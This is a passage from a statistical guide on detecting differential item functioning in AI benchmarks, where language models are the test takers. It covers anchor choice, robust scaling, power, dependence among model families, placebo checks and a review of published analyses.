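Under the two-parameter model with uniform DIF, the log-odds that a focal model of ability $\theta$ solves item $j$ are $a_j\theta + d_j + \delta_j$. The item effect $\delta_j$ is positive if the item is easier for the focal group. Wallin and Huang add a constant $c$ to the ability of every focal model and subtract $a_jc$ from every item effect:

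$$\theta^* = \theta + c, \qquad \delta_j^* = \delta_j - a_jc$$

The two changes cancel:

$$a_j\theta^* + d_j + \delta_j^* = a_j\theta + a_jc + d_j + \delta_j - a_jc = a_j\theta + d_j + \delta_j$$

Every focal model keeps the same chance of success on every item, so both sets of numbers fit the response matrix equally well. More models or more answers would not help tell them apart. The constant $c$ is the false credit from the earlier example, in which the focal group's ability was overestimated by 0.24 logits.

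Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five items that all have a discrimination of 1. The first three have no DIF, and the last two are easier for the focal group. Making an item the anchor sets its DIF effect to zero.

| Anchor | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Change in focal group's average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of items 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
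| Item 5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

With item 5 as the anchor, the three sound items look 0.8 logits harder for the focal group, and the group looks 0.8 logits more able. Suppose item 1 has a difficulty of 0. In the first row, a focal model of ability 0 has a 50% chance of solving it. In the second row, the same model has an ability of 0.8, but the item is 0.8 logits harder for it, so its chance is still 50%.

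If discriminations can also differ between the groups, the data don't determine the spread of the focal group's abilities either. Multiplying those abilities by $s$ and dividing every focal discrimination by $s$ leaves every chance of a correct answer unchanged. To test for non-uniform DIF, the analyst must therefore assume that the anchors have equal discriminations in both groups too.

### Anchors, rest scores and purification

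The most direct solution is to choose the anchors in advance and assume they are free of DIF. One DIF-free anchor is enough in principle, but the estimates are imprecise. With 40 models per group, the standard error of the DIF estimate for another item is at least 0.63 logits with one anchor, 0.50 with four and 0.46 with 25. Most of the gain in precision comes from the first few anchors, and each additional one adds to the risk of including an item that has DIF.

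An analyst with no anchors can match models on the rest score, the total score without the item under study. The other items set the scale, so this works if they have no DIF or if their DIF cancels out. A related method tests each item against all the others, then keeps the four items with the least apparent DIF as anchors. In *Anchor Point Selection*, Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) simulated a 40-item test to compare this method with several others. When 40% of the items favoured the focal group, the method's false alarm rate reached 25%, five times the intended rate. The rate rose with sample size, because a larger sample makes the estimates more precise without removing their bias.

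Purification tries to remove faulty items from the scale. Halpin's workshop on DIF describes the usual two stages:

1. Test each item using all the others as anchors, and remove the items with significant DIF from the anchor set.
2. Test the items again using the remaining anchors.

Analysts can repeat this purification until the anchor set stops changing. But each anchor set affects which items look faulty, and those results determine the next set, so a stable set can still be wrong. Purification relies on the first round being accurate enough to improve the anchors. According to *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2024), purification no longer controls false alarms when about a quarter or more of the items have DIF in the same direction. The same caution applies to any rule that uses the responses under study to pick anchors.

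Another problem, raised by Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, is that the final tests treat the selected anchors as if the analyst had known them from the start. The p-values ignore the uncertainty in the selection, so the true rate of false alarms may be higher than the stated one.

### Regularisation and robust scaling

Regularisation estimates all the item effects at once, with a penalty on their total size. In its most common form, the lasso, the analyst minimises

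$$-\ln L + \lambda\sum_j|\delta_j|$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the responses. The penalty makes many of the estimated effects exactly zero, and those items serve as the anchors. A larger $\lambda$ usually leaves more zeros. This method assumes that DIF is sparse, meaning that most items have none. An estimate of zero does not show that an item is sound, since the penalty produces zeros by design. The results can also depend on how the analyst chooses $\lambda$, and the lasso does not provide valid p-values for individual items.

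Chen and colleagues use the same idea without a penalty on the fit. They treat any one item as a temporary anchor, fit the model, and then choose the shift $c$ that minimises

$$\sum_j|\delta_j - a_jc|$$

If all discriminations are equal, the best shift is the median of the item effects. In the five-item example with item 5 as the temporary anchor, the effects are −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. Their median is −0.8, and subtracting it restores the correct values. Unlike the lasso, this method gives valid confidence intervals and p-values if the assumption about the pattern of DIF holds.

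If all items have equal discriminations, the assumption must hold when more than half of them are free of DIF. If the largest discrimination is twice the smallest, the guarantee requires more than two-thirds, because items with higher discriminations carry more weight. Suppose six items without DIF have a discrimination of 1 and four items with DIF have a discrimination of 2. If all four imply the same false difference in ability, their combined weight of 8 exceeds the other items' 6, and the method treats the four as normal. Benchmarks are at real risk of this because items that share a spurious feature can have inflated discriminations.

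Halpin's robust scaling treats items with DIF as outliers. The analyst fits the two-parameter model separately in each group and calculates for every item

$$Y_j = \frac{d_{j1} - d_{j0}}{a_{j1}}$$

where the second subscript is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group. This is the difference in ability that item $j$ would imply if it had no DIF. (It is nearly the same as Halpin and Gilbert's treatment effect on an item, but uses the focal group's discrimination.) The procedure starts from a robust central value, such as the median of the $Y_j$, then calculates a weighted average in which items far from the centre count for less. Items beyond a cutoff get no weight at all. The cutoff for each item depends on its standard error, so that about 5% of sound items would fall outside it.

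Robust scaling assumes that fewer than half of the items have DIF of the same size and direction. Halpin tested it on a simulated 16-item test with 500 people per group, in which every affected item was harder for one group by the same amount. False alarms stayed near the intended rate until seven of the 16 items were affected. The Mantel-Haenszel test, the likelihood-ratio test and a lasso method all deteriorated with fewer affected items. However, when only one item had DIF, robust scaling usually detected it less often than the likelihood-ratio test did. Halpin considers the method most suitable for groups of at least 350. Analysts who have enough models can use the R package *robustDIF* (Halpin, 2026), which accepts fitted models from standard item response software.

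Halpin also applied the method to real data from ten questions about young children's learning, which UNICEF asked caregivers in Fiji and Vietnam. The likelihood-ratio test with purification flagged all ten questions. Robust scaling flagged seven, which left three that could link the two countries' scales. More than half of the questions had DIF, but some favoured one country and some the other, so no large group of them shifted the scale in one direction.

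*Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (Halpin, 2024) suggests comparing two estimates of the difference in ability, one that weights all items equally and a robust one that gives less weight to items with DIF. A large gap between them means that conclusions about the groups depend on the items with DIF. This is a useful check for a leaderboard, but the robust estimate is better only if most items are sound.

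### Comparing items in pairs

Some comparisons need no common scale. Under the Rasch model, a shift in the focal group's ability changes all of its item effects by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same:

$$(d_{j1} - d_{k1}) - (d_{j0} - d_{k0}) = \delta_j - \delta_k$$

*A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* (Bechger and Maris, 2014) defines DIF as a property of pairs of items. If item $j$ is one logit harder than item $k$ for reference models but two logits harder for focal models, the pair has DIF. The test does not require assuming that particular items are sound, but it cannot show which item in the pair is responsible. Finding no DIF in a pair also does not prove that both items are sound, because they may be affected equally.

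Items that keep their relative difficulties in both groups form a cluster, and any cluster can serve as an anchor set. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) uses an invented three-item arithmetic test for pupils at the end of primary school and the start of secondary school. The difference in difficulty between items 2 and 3 is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of item 1, a plain subtraction, changes relative to both. An analyst who trusts the majority of items would use items 2 and 3 as anchors. An expert on the curriculum might prefer item 1, because it is the only item that both groups should find easy, while the others require the order of operations and fractions. Both choices fit the data equally well, but with the same pass mark, half of the second group passes under one choice and only about 10% under the other.

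They also analysed a 15-item section of an intelligence test for 12-year-olds, which is closer to the problem of answer format. One sample of 424 children took it on a computer and another 572 took it on paper. The items looked identical, but their relative difficulties differed significantly between the samples. The items seemed to form clusters of seven, five and three, though the researchers identified these by inspecting the same data. No cluster contained a majority of the items. Selecting the largest cluster would have meant using the seven items without evidence that they were the ones unaffected by the format.

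Pairwise comparison is difficult on large benchmarks because a thousand items form 499,500 pairs, and a difference between two items is harder to estimate than a single effect estimated with many anchors. It is more useful on a few dozen items, or on the average difficulties of item groups defined beforehand.

### When most items have the feature

Putting the groups on a common scale is hardest when most of a benchmark's items share a feature that disadvantages one group. For example, a benchmark might have ten items with a discrimination of 1. Six are 0.8 logits harder for the focal group than for equally able reference models, and the other four have no DIF.

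| How the analyst sets the scale | Error in focal group's ability | Apparent DIF on the six affected items | Apparent DIF on the four clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean item is the anchor | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| The average effect is zero | −0.48 | −0.32 | +0.48 |
| The median effect is zero | −0.80 | 0 | +0.80 |

Under the median rule, the six affected items look normal and the four clean ones appear to favour the focal group by 0.8 logits. The rule also underestimates the focal group's ability by 0.8 logits. Averaging the effects makes all ten items look faulty but still does slightly better, so a robust estimate like the median can be further from the truth than a naive one like the average.

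Purification can produce the same error. In the first round, a clean item has six affected items among its nine anchors, so it looks about 0.53 logits too easy for the focal group. An affected item has only five affected items among its anchors, and it looks 0.36 logits too hard. With 200 models per group, those effects are at most about 2.5 and 1.7 standard errors, so the clean items are more likely to reach significance and be removed from the anchor set. If all four clean items are removed and the six affected items stay, the clean items show an apparent DIF of the full 0.8 logits in the second round. With much larger groups, all ten items would be significant in the first round and no anchors would be left.

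Deleting the flagged items would then make the benchmark worse. Suppose all ten items have a difficulty of 0 for the reference group. A reference model of ability 0 averages 50% on the benchmark, and an equally able focal model averages 39%. Once the four flagged items, which are the clean ones, are deleted, the focal model averages 31%. No remaining item shows DIF, so the gap looks like a difference in ability.

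Halpin gives an informal argument that no method can avoid this using the responses alone. If exactly half of the items have the same DIF, shifting the scale by that amount makes the clean items appear affected and the affected ones appear clean. Counting items cannot settle which version is right, and if more than half are affected, it favours the wrong one. Strobl and colleagues simulated a test on which 60% of items had equal DIF, and most of the methods they compared treated this majority as clean. When the researchers accepted either labelling as correct, the results were again close to those for tests with fewer affected items. This means the methods could usually separate the two clusters but could not identify which was clean.

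Strobl and colleagues therefore recommend plotting how well the groups align at every possible shift instead of reporting only the best one. They measure alignment with the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality, which is high when the DIF is concentrated in a few items. In the ten-item example, the index peaks at 0.6 at the shift that makes the four clean items look faulty, and at 0.4 at the correct shift, 0.8 logits away. A benchmark analyst who sees two peaks should examine how the two clusters of items differ. If the six items in one cluster all have a long wrong option and the four in the other do not, it is reasonable to use the four as anchors, even though they are the minority.

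A common feature does not always cause this problem, because its effects can run in both directions, as they do with option length. If three of ten items were 0.8 logits easier for the focal group, three were 0.8 logits harder and four were clean, both the mean and the median effect would be zero, and all three rules in the table would give the correct answer. The dangerous features are those that favour the same group on most items, such as an answer format that one model family handles badly. (If such a feature affects every item equally, there are no clean items to find.)

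### Where a benchmark's anchors could come from

Educational testers usually have to find anchors among existing questions, but benchmark developers can more easily make new ones because they can give the same models more items at any time. The anchors need to measure the benchmark's construct without containing the suspected feature, and the developer should choose them before seeing any DIF results.

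**Newly written items** are the best choice when the suspected feature is a leak, because no model can have memorised a question that did not exist when its training ended. The developer needs a record of when the items were written, each model's training cutoff, and assurance that nobody published the items before the test. Writers should follow the original benchmark's specification and cover its topics in similar proportions. If the anchors tested only algebra, geometry items could show DIF for the reason given in Zieky's example. Reviewers who do not know the groups' results should also check the new items for the suspected feature.

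One way to check the new items is to see whether their relative difficulties are the same in both groups. If the relative difficulties differ, at least some of the items are unsuitable. Even if they match, the items could share a feature that affects them all equally, so their content still needs review. Selecting items on which the two groups have equal success rates would be a mistake, because it would assume the groups are equally able, and the anchors are supposed to help find out whether they are.

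**Items with the feature removed** are useful when an editor can change the feature without altering the problem, as with option length. In the ten-item example, suppose an editor makes the options equally long in two of the six affected items. The benchmark then has six clean items and four affected ones, so the median rule gives the right answer. Editing only two items raises the estimate of the focal group's ability by 0.8 logits, which is strong evidence that the original scale depended on the feature. The two edited items should also move from the cluster of six to the cluster of four. If they don't, either the edit failed to remove the feature or something else distinguishes the clusters.

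To use these anchors, the analyst needs evidence that the edit did nothing else that affects the groups differently. Subject experts should confirm that each edited item requires the same knowledge and reasoning as before. The developer can also make a control edit of similar size that leaves the feature in place, like Kumar's rewordings. If the control edit changes an item's relative difficulty between the groups, the edited items are not safe anchors. When fitting the response model, the analyst should include only one version of each item per AI model, because an AI model's answers to two versions are likely to agree for reasons other than general ability.

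**Randomised versions** are useful when an item must have the feature in some form. Every multiple-choice item, for example, has to put the right answer somewhere, but the position can vary. If four options are in random order, a model that always guesses the first one will be right a quarter of the time, the same as if it guessed at random. With one random order per model, an item's right answer would come first for about 10 of 40 models, give or take three. Rotating the options so that every model sees the right answer once in each position balances the positions exactly.

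The developer should record the option order that each model received and check that it does not depend on the item or the group. The developer should also compare success rates across positions of the correct option. A strong preference for one position could override a model's partial knowledge and lower its average success on all the randomised items, which the analyst would count as lower ability. This is unlikely to be a serious problem if success rates hardly vary with position in either group. Randomising the order does not address other features, so leakage may still affect an item's results after its options are shuffled.

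Comparing two kinds of anchor provides a further check. Wallin and Huang recommend reporting any disagreement between plausible ways of setting the scale, instead of choosing the one that fits best. With 40 models per group and 30 anchors of each kind, the difference between the two estimates of the focal group's relative ability has a standard error of at least 0.12 logits. A disagreement of 0.8 logits would be far too large to attribute to chance, so the developer would know that at least one set of anchors was unsound.

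## False alarms and missed effects when the test takers are models

Even with sound anchors, a DIF analysis can flag clean items and miss faulty ones, especially when there are few models and many of them are closely related.

### Too few models

The ETS boundary for large DIF is a delta of 1.5, or 0.64 logits. A standard approximation gives the number of models $n$ that each group needs to detect a gap of $\delta$ logits:

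$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}$$

Here $p$ is the success rate on the item, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For an item that half of the models solve, the formula gives about 154 models per group. It treats estimated log-odds as normally distributed. It also assumes independent models, perfect matching on ability and similar success rates in both groups, so real analyses usually need more models. An item that 90% of models solve needs about 430 per group, because few models fail it and the failures provide most of the information.

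With 40 models per group, the chance of detecting a gap of 0.64 logits on an item of medium difficulty is only about 30%. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. By the same approximation, the chance of detecting a 0.64-logit gap with groups of that size is about 14%, and the gap would have to be 2.1 logits to have an 80% chance of being detected.

Small groups also inflate the estimates that reach significance. With 40 models per group, an estimate must exceed 0.88 logits to be significant, so every significant estimate of a true 0.64-logit gap is too large. These estimates average about 1.2 logits, nearly twice the true value.

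Analysts often can't collect more models, but they can gain statistical power by testing items in bundles, which combines many small effects, or by giving the same models two versions of each item. If a model's answers to the two versions correlate at 0.5, about 77 models are enough to detect a change of 0.64 logits, compared with 308 models in two separate groups. An analyst who finds no DIF should also report the smallest gap the analysis could reliably have detected, because finding none with 32 models is very weak evidence that none exists.

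### Hundreds of tests at once

If an analyst tests 200 clean items at the 5% level, about ten will look faulty by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the analyst flags an item only if its p-value is below 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5%, but raises the required number of models from 154 to about 400 per group.

False discovery rate control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false flags among all the flags. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values of the $m$ items from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

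$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share, such as 5%. The analyst then flags the first $k$ items. If 30 of 200 items have p-values of 0.0075 or less, for instance, the method flags at least those 30. Chance alone would put about 1.5 of 200 clean items below 0.0075, which is 5% of 30.

The following calculation assumes 200 independent models per group and 200 items of medium difficulty, of which 20 have DIF of 0.64 logits.

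| Rule | p-value needed | Faulty items flagged (of 20) | Clean items flagged (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 17.8 | 9.0 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | About 0.003 | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| Bonferroni | 0.00025 | 6.4 | 0.05 |

False discovery rate control is the better choice when experts will review the flagged items, because one wrong flag takes only a little of their time. Bonferroni makes more sense if each flag leads to a public claim about a particular item.

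Neither method can correct p-values that were calculated wrongly. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* controlled the false discovery rate at 5% and still flagged almost half of the MGSM items on average. If the standard errors were right, multiple testing can't explain most of those flags. But the formula for the standard errors treats every model as an independent test taker, which can make them too small. It also ignores that the same models answered every language version, which can make them too large. It is hard to say which error was bigger.

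Another way to set the cutoff is to simulate data without DIF. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* generated 5,000 such response matrices from its fitted response model, keeping each AI model's company label, and computed the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio for every item in each matrix. It set a separate cutoff for each item, which the simulated data exceeded 5% of the time. It also set a stricter cutoff using the largest value in each matrix, so that only 5% of the matrices would produce any flag. The item-specific cutoffs flagged 94 of the 398 items, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The stricter cutoff flagged 13.

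This approach doesn't rely on large-sample formulas, which is useful with only 32 models. But the artificial data are only as realistic as the response model, which allowed the AI models to differ in just one ability and treated their answers as otherwise unrelated. The extra flags could therefore come from real DIF, from differences in other abilities, or from similarities between models from the same company.

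### Models that are not independent

Two fine-tuned versions of one base model share most of their knowledge and gaps. Matching on ability doesn't remove this similarity, because the similarity is in which particular items they pass or fail. If the base model never learned a fact, all its fine-tuned versions may fail an item that depends on it, whatever their overall ability. Repeated runs of one model are even more alike.

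If $n$ responses come in clusters of $m$, and responses in the same cluster have a correlation of $\rho$ after matching on ability, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent responses. Twenty runs each of six models produce 120 responses. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same model, those are worth about 11. Even an unlimited number of runs would be worth no more than 12.

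A hundred models in ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between models in the same family, provide about as much information as 27 independent models. If each family belongs entirely to one group, the true standard error of the DIF estimate is 1.9 times the value from an ordinary test, which assumes the models are independent. The test's false alarm rate is then about 31% instead of 5%, so it would falsely flag about 62 of 200 items that have no DIF. Detecting large DIF on a single item would take about 570 models from 57 families in each group.

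Public leaderboards can't supply that many. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) found that 1,000 entries on a leaderboard of open-weight models contained 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of base family and size. They consider this redundancy harmless for estimating item parameters, and report that difficulties estimated from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.99. But both halves contain models from the same families, so the correlation doesn't show that the difficulties would be the same for new families. If models within each combination answered identically, the standard error of an item's difficulty would be at least 0.28 logits, not 0.06.

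Dependence among related models is less of a problem when every family contributes models to both groups. For example, an analyst studying preference training could take one model with that training and one without it from each base model. The base model's quirks then affect both groups and largely cancel, and an ordinary test becomes too conservative, flagging too few items instead of too many.

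**Clustered standard errors** are the simplest correction when whole families belong to one group. In a logistic regression, the analyst first calculates each model's error, its actual result $y_i$ minus the predicted chance $\hat p_i$. The method adds up these errors within each family before squaring them:

$$V = A^{-1}\left(\sum_f s_f s_f^\top\right)A^{-1}, \qquad s_f = \sum_{i \in f} x_i\,(y_i - \hat p_i)$$

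Here $x_i$ contains the model's matching score, its group and a constant, and $A$ is the information matrix from the ordinary regression. The square roots of the diagonal of $V$ are the standard errors. Siblings' errors mostly cancel within each sum if they are independent, but if the siblings all fail together, the sum is large and so is the standard error.

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. Paquin and Jain's analysis shows how much the way standard errors are computed can matter, although they clustered items by subject instead of models by family. They tested whether nine features of question wording predict difficulty differently in STEM and non-STEM items of MMLU. After a correction for multiple testing, five differences were significant with standard errors that treated items as independent, two with standard errors clustered by subject, and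 one with a bootstrap that resampled whole subjects.

**Multilevel methods** include the clusters in the response model itself. Chen Kaptur, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning (DIF) in Self-Reported Health Survey Data*, describe a multilevel logistic regression for DIF. Applied to model families, the equation for one item would be

$$\log\frac{P_i}{1-P_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1X_i + \beta_2G_i + U_{f(i)} + V_{f(i)}G_i$$

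As before, $X_i$ is the matching score and $G_i$ the group. The random effect $U_f$ is family $f$'s own advantage on the item, and $V_f$ is how far the family's DIF departs from the average $\beta_2$. (They also let the effect of the matching score vary between clusters.) We can estimate $V_f$ only if the family has models in both groups. With about ten families, even the spread of $U_f$ is hard to estimate from a single item.

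A **family bootstrap** needs fewer assumptions. It draws whole model families at random with replacement, repeats the analysis on each resulting set of models, and uses the spread of the DIF estimates as the standard error. Each repetition must redo any purification or anchor selection, or the standard error will leave out the uncertainty from those steps.

The analyst can instead shuffle the group labels of whole families and see how often a random assignment gives a gap as large as the real one. This works best if the groups have similar abilities. With three families per group there are only 20 possible assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. A Bonferroni correction for 200 items would require at least eight families per group. If each group consists of a single company's models, the analyst can't shuffle at the level of companies. The analysis can still describe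 how the two sets of models differ, but it can't show whether the difference is unusual for two companies.

### A simulation of clustered test takers

Multilevel methods are not always better than ordinary ones. In *Detecting differential item functioning in presence of multilevel data*, Svetina Valdivia, Huang and Botter (2024) compared two methods of each kind on simulated data. Their test had 20 items, with parameters from an international mathematics assessment. The simulated test takers came in 10 or 30 clusters, like pupils in schools, with up to 25 or 50 members each. The researchers also varied how unequal the clusters were in size, how much they differed in ability, whether the focal group was less able, and whether two of the items had DIF of 0, 0.5 or 1.0. This gave 144 conditions, each with 100 simulated datasets.

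| Method | False alarm rate across conditions (%) | Detection of DIF of 0.5 with 10 clusters of 25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Mantel-Haenszel | 3.6 to 6.1 | 55.9 |
| Ordinary Wald | 2.6 to 4.9 | 35.0 |
| Multilevel Mantel-Haenszel | 5.3 to 26.3 | 55.0 |
| Multilevel Wald | 2.5 to 4.3 | 38.5 |

The multilevel Mantel-Haenszel test had the highest false alarm rate, reaching 26.3% with 30 clusters of 50, equally able groups and DIF of 1.0 in the two affected items. The ordinary version's rate never exceeded 6.1%, and it detected DIF at least as often in the small samples.

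The simulation did not include the conditions in which ordinary tests should fail, so it does not show that they are safe for comparing model families. Models in a family share successes and failures on particular items, and in many comparisons the whole family belongs to one group. Each simulated cluster instead contained members of both groups, as a school contains boys and girls, and the clusters differed only in ability, which matching takes into account.

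### Matching on a noisy score

Two models with the same observed score need not be equally able. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between models. If it is $\rho$ within each group, reference and focal models with equal observed scores differ in expected true score by

$$(1-\rho)(\mu_R - \mu_F)$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ are the group averages. With a reliability of 0.8 and averages 10 points apart, the difference is 2 points. The reference models at each score really are slightly better, so they do better on an item outside the matching score, and this looks like DIF.

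Benchmark length matters a great deal. Suppose models have about an 80% chance of answering each item correctly, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points within each group.

| Items in the matching score | Random error in a score (points) | Reliability | True difference at equal observed scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 | 0.44 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
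| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.98 | 0.2 |

So matching error is nearly harmless on a long benchmark, but it can be serious when an analyst studies one short subject slice and matches models on their scores from that slice. Reliability also falls when the models' true scores are close together. If those scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, the reliability of the 100-item test would be 0.5 and the false gap would be 5 points.

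Which items show this false DIF depends on the matching score. Suppose the groups are two logits apart in ability and reliability is 0.8, so models with equal scores still differ by about 0.4 logits between groups. With a rest score, which excludes the item being tested, an item with a discrimination of 1 shows a false delta of about −0.9 if the focal group is the weaker one. With a total score that includes the item, the error disappears under the Rasch model, but Wallin and Huang point out that this does not hold under the two-parameter model. If the average discrimination is 1, an item with a discrimination of 2 again shows a false delta of roughly −0.9, and items with below-average discrimination appear to favour the weaker group.

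The regression adjustment in SIBTEST corrects for noise in the matching score. An item response model avoids matching on a noisy score, but it needs more AI models as test takers and a response curve that fits the data. For a short slice, the analyst can match on the whole benchmark score instead, if the slice and the rest of the benchmark measure the same ability.

### Poor overlap and wrong curves

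Score strata with very few models from one group contribute little to a Mantel-Haenszel test. Suppose that five strata, ordered from weakest to strongest, contain 2, 8, 20, 30 and 40 reference models, and that 100 focal models are distributed in the reverse order. The comparison is then about as precise as one with 53 evenly spread models per group. The analyst can add weaker reference models or stronger focal ones. If none exist, limiting the comparison to the score range that both groups share, and reporting that limit, is better than relying on curves that extend beyond the data.

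When the groups barely overlap in ability, leaving out a ceiling from the item response model can cause false DIF, just as leaving out a guessing floor can. For example, even excellent models might match an ambiguous answer key only 90% of the time. If the item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 in both groups, reference models with an ability of 3 succeed 86% of the time and focal models with an ability of 0 succeed 45%. A Rasch analysis then estimates a difficulty of 1.2 for the reference group and 0.2 for the focal group, so the item appears one logit harder for the stronger group.

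Less obvious errors in the shape of the curve can have the same effect. Wallin and Huang cite work by Huang, Bolt and Lyu on TIMSS, an international study of school mathematics and science, in which part of the DIF between countries disappeared when each item could have an asymmetric curve. An analyst can check for such errors by plotting success rates against ability within each group, or by adding a squared matching score to the logistic regression. If DIF disappears with a more flexible curve, the original curve's shape probably caused it.

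### Hypotheses chosen after the flags

When an analyst searches a list of flagged items for a shared feature, the one they find may be a coincidence. Suppose that ten of 200 clean items are flagged by chance. A feature that half of all the items have will appear in at least eight of those ten about 5% of the time. If the analyst checks 20 unrelated features this common, such as long options, negations, numbers or proper names, the chance that at least one will appear in eight or more of the flagged items is about two in three. Testing that feature on the same responses will then seem to confirm the pattern.

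The analyst has similar freedom in choosing the groups, matching score and cutoff. The best protection is to make these choices before looking at the results. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* chose its groups in advance, and Paquin and Jain took their division of subjects from the designers of MMLU. An analyst who wants to explore can search for features in half of the items and test the most promising one in the other half. If the claim is meant to hold for new models, the test should also use model families left out of the search.

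### Placebo groups

All these errors can occur together, and their combined effect is hard to calculate, but a placebo comparison measures it directly. The analyst runs the complete procedure on groups that should not differ in their reliance on the suspected feature and counts the flags. Zeinfeld and colleagues used this kind of check, also called a negative control, in their comparison of people and chatbots.

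A simple check for false alarms is to split the reference group at random into two halves and compare them. The split should keep families intact if the real comparison does, because splitting every family evenly would cancel the quirks that may be causing false alarms. Ten families allow 126 even splits, which is enough to show how much the number of flags varies by chance. If a test at the 5% level flags 20% of items on average across these splits, its standard errors are too small.

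Random halves are about equally able, however, so they can't reveal errors that arise from differences in ability. A second placebo comparison should therefore use groups that differ in ability as much as the real groups do. The analyst could divide the reference models into stronger and weaker halves using their results on a different benchmark, since using the same one would put models that were merely lucky on it in the stronger half. This comparison is harder to interpret than the random one, because reliance on a feature may itself change with ability.

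Placebo groups are usually smaller than the real ones, so their estimated effects vary more. The analyst should compare the share of significant items, or repeat the real analysis with groups of the same reduced size. Other pairs of companies are a useful baseline for a comparison of two companies. If most pairs produce a dozen flagged items, a dozen between OpenAI and Anthropic is not evidence that this pair is unusual, though the items may still have real DIF.

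### A checklist for the analysis

1. Write down the groups, the suspected feature, the items that have it, the matching score and the anchors before looking at any DIF results.
2. Count independent families as well as models, and calculate the smallest DIF that the analysis could detect 80% of the time.
3. Plot both groups' abilities and report how many models lie in the shared range.
4. Calculate the reliability of the matching score within each group, and the false gap it would produce.
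5. Check the shape of the item curves, especially near the floor and the ceiling.
6. Use standard errors or resampling that respect model families.
7. Correct for the number of items tested, and report every effect size with its confidence interval.
8. Run placebo groups through the same procedure, once with random halves and once with a realistic gap in ability. If they produce about as many flags as the real groups, don't interpret the real flags.
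9. Test any explanation that emerged from the flags on new items or new model families.

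## What published analyses of AI systems have found

Few researchers have run DIF analyses with AI models as the test takers, and nearly all the results date from 2026. Four analyses of capability or safety tests are detailed enough to assess.

| Analysis | Comparison | Items | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeinfeld and colleagues | Students and six chatbots | 22 and 40 | Logistic regression flagged 10 in each test |
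| *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* | English and translated versions | 250 and 400 | 48% and 32% of tested items flagged |
| *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* | OpenAI and Anthropic models | 398 | 13 flagged, or 1 after matching within item types |
| Zheng and Yang | Five model families | 1,267 to 14,042 in each of five benchmarks | Family effects that partly replicate |

Earlier work on measurement invariance mostly used personality tests. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) concluded that either current language models do not have human personality or the tests measure something else in them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which Dorner and colleagues gave a standard personality questionnaire to three language models. The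 models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in people. A conventional measure of reliability could still look good despite these problems.

Two recent comparisons are close to DIF analysis but have a different purpose. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' answers to the same items in Chinese and English. It does not call the differences conventional DIF because it does not match on an underlying trait. In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, four language models answered a depression questionnaire as people of different demographic groups. Their answers showed DIF by gender, but in a different pattern from human data.

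### Students and chatbots

Zeinfeld and colleagues' comparison builds on attempts to detect cheating, including Sorenson and Hanson (2024), who used Rasch analysis to identify chatbot use on general chemistry exams, and Strugatski and Alexandron (2025), who used item response theory to distinguish chatbot answers from human ones. Such methods can work because chatbots and students find different items hard. In Zeinfeld and colleagues' chemistry data, 37% of students and 80% of chatbot runs solved item 19, while 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs solved item 6. At least 32% of chatbot runs therefore solved item 19 but failed item 6. If students' answers to the two items were independent, about 3% of students would have done the same.

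The chemistry test had 22 multiple-choice items, which 931 students took while preparing for a high-school leaving exam. The second test was the quantitative section of a university entrance exam, with 40 items and over 4,800 respondents. The chatbots were an older and a newer model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each one received the whole test as a PDF and returned a list of answers, 20 times over. The researchers then reduced the larger group to get about ten people per chatbot run. (The published chemistry success rates are all multiples of 1/96, so they seem to come from 96 of the 120 runs.)

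They removed people whose scores were outside the chatbots' range, then matched the remaining people with chatbots on the rest score. They flagged an item if the result was significant and the effect was large enough. For the Mantel-Haenszel test, the odds of a correct answer had to differ by a factor of at least 1.5. For logistic regression, R-squared had to rise by at least 0.035. This was a demanding threshold because they used McFadden's R-squared, which usually gives smaller values than Nagelkerke's. In the earlier 80-model example, the change in R-squared would be about 0.030 with McFadden's version instead of 0.046.

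| Test and method | Items reported as easier for chatbots | Items reported as harder for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, logistic regression | 12, 16, 17, 19 | 5–7, 14, 15, 22 |
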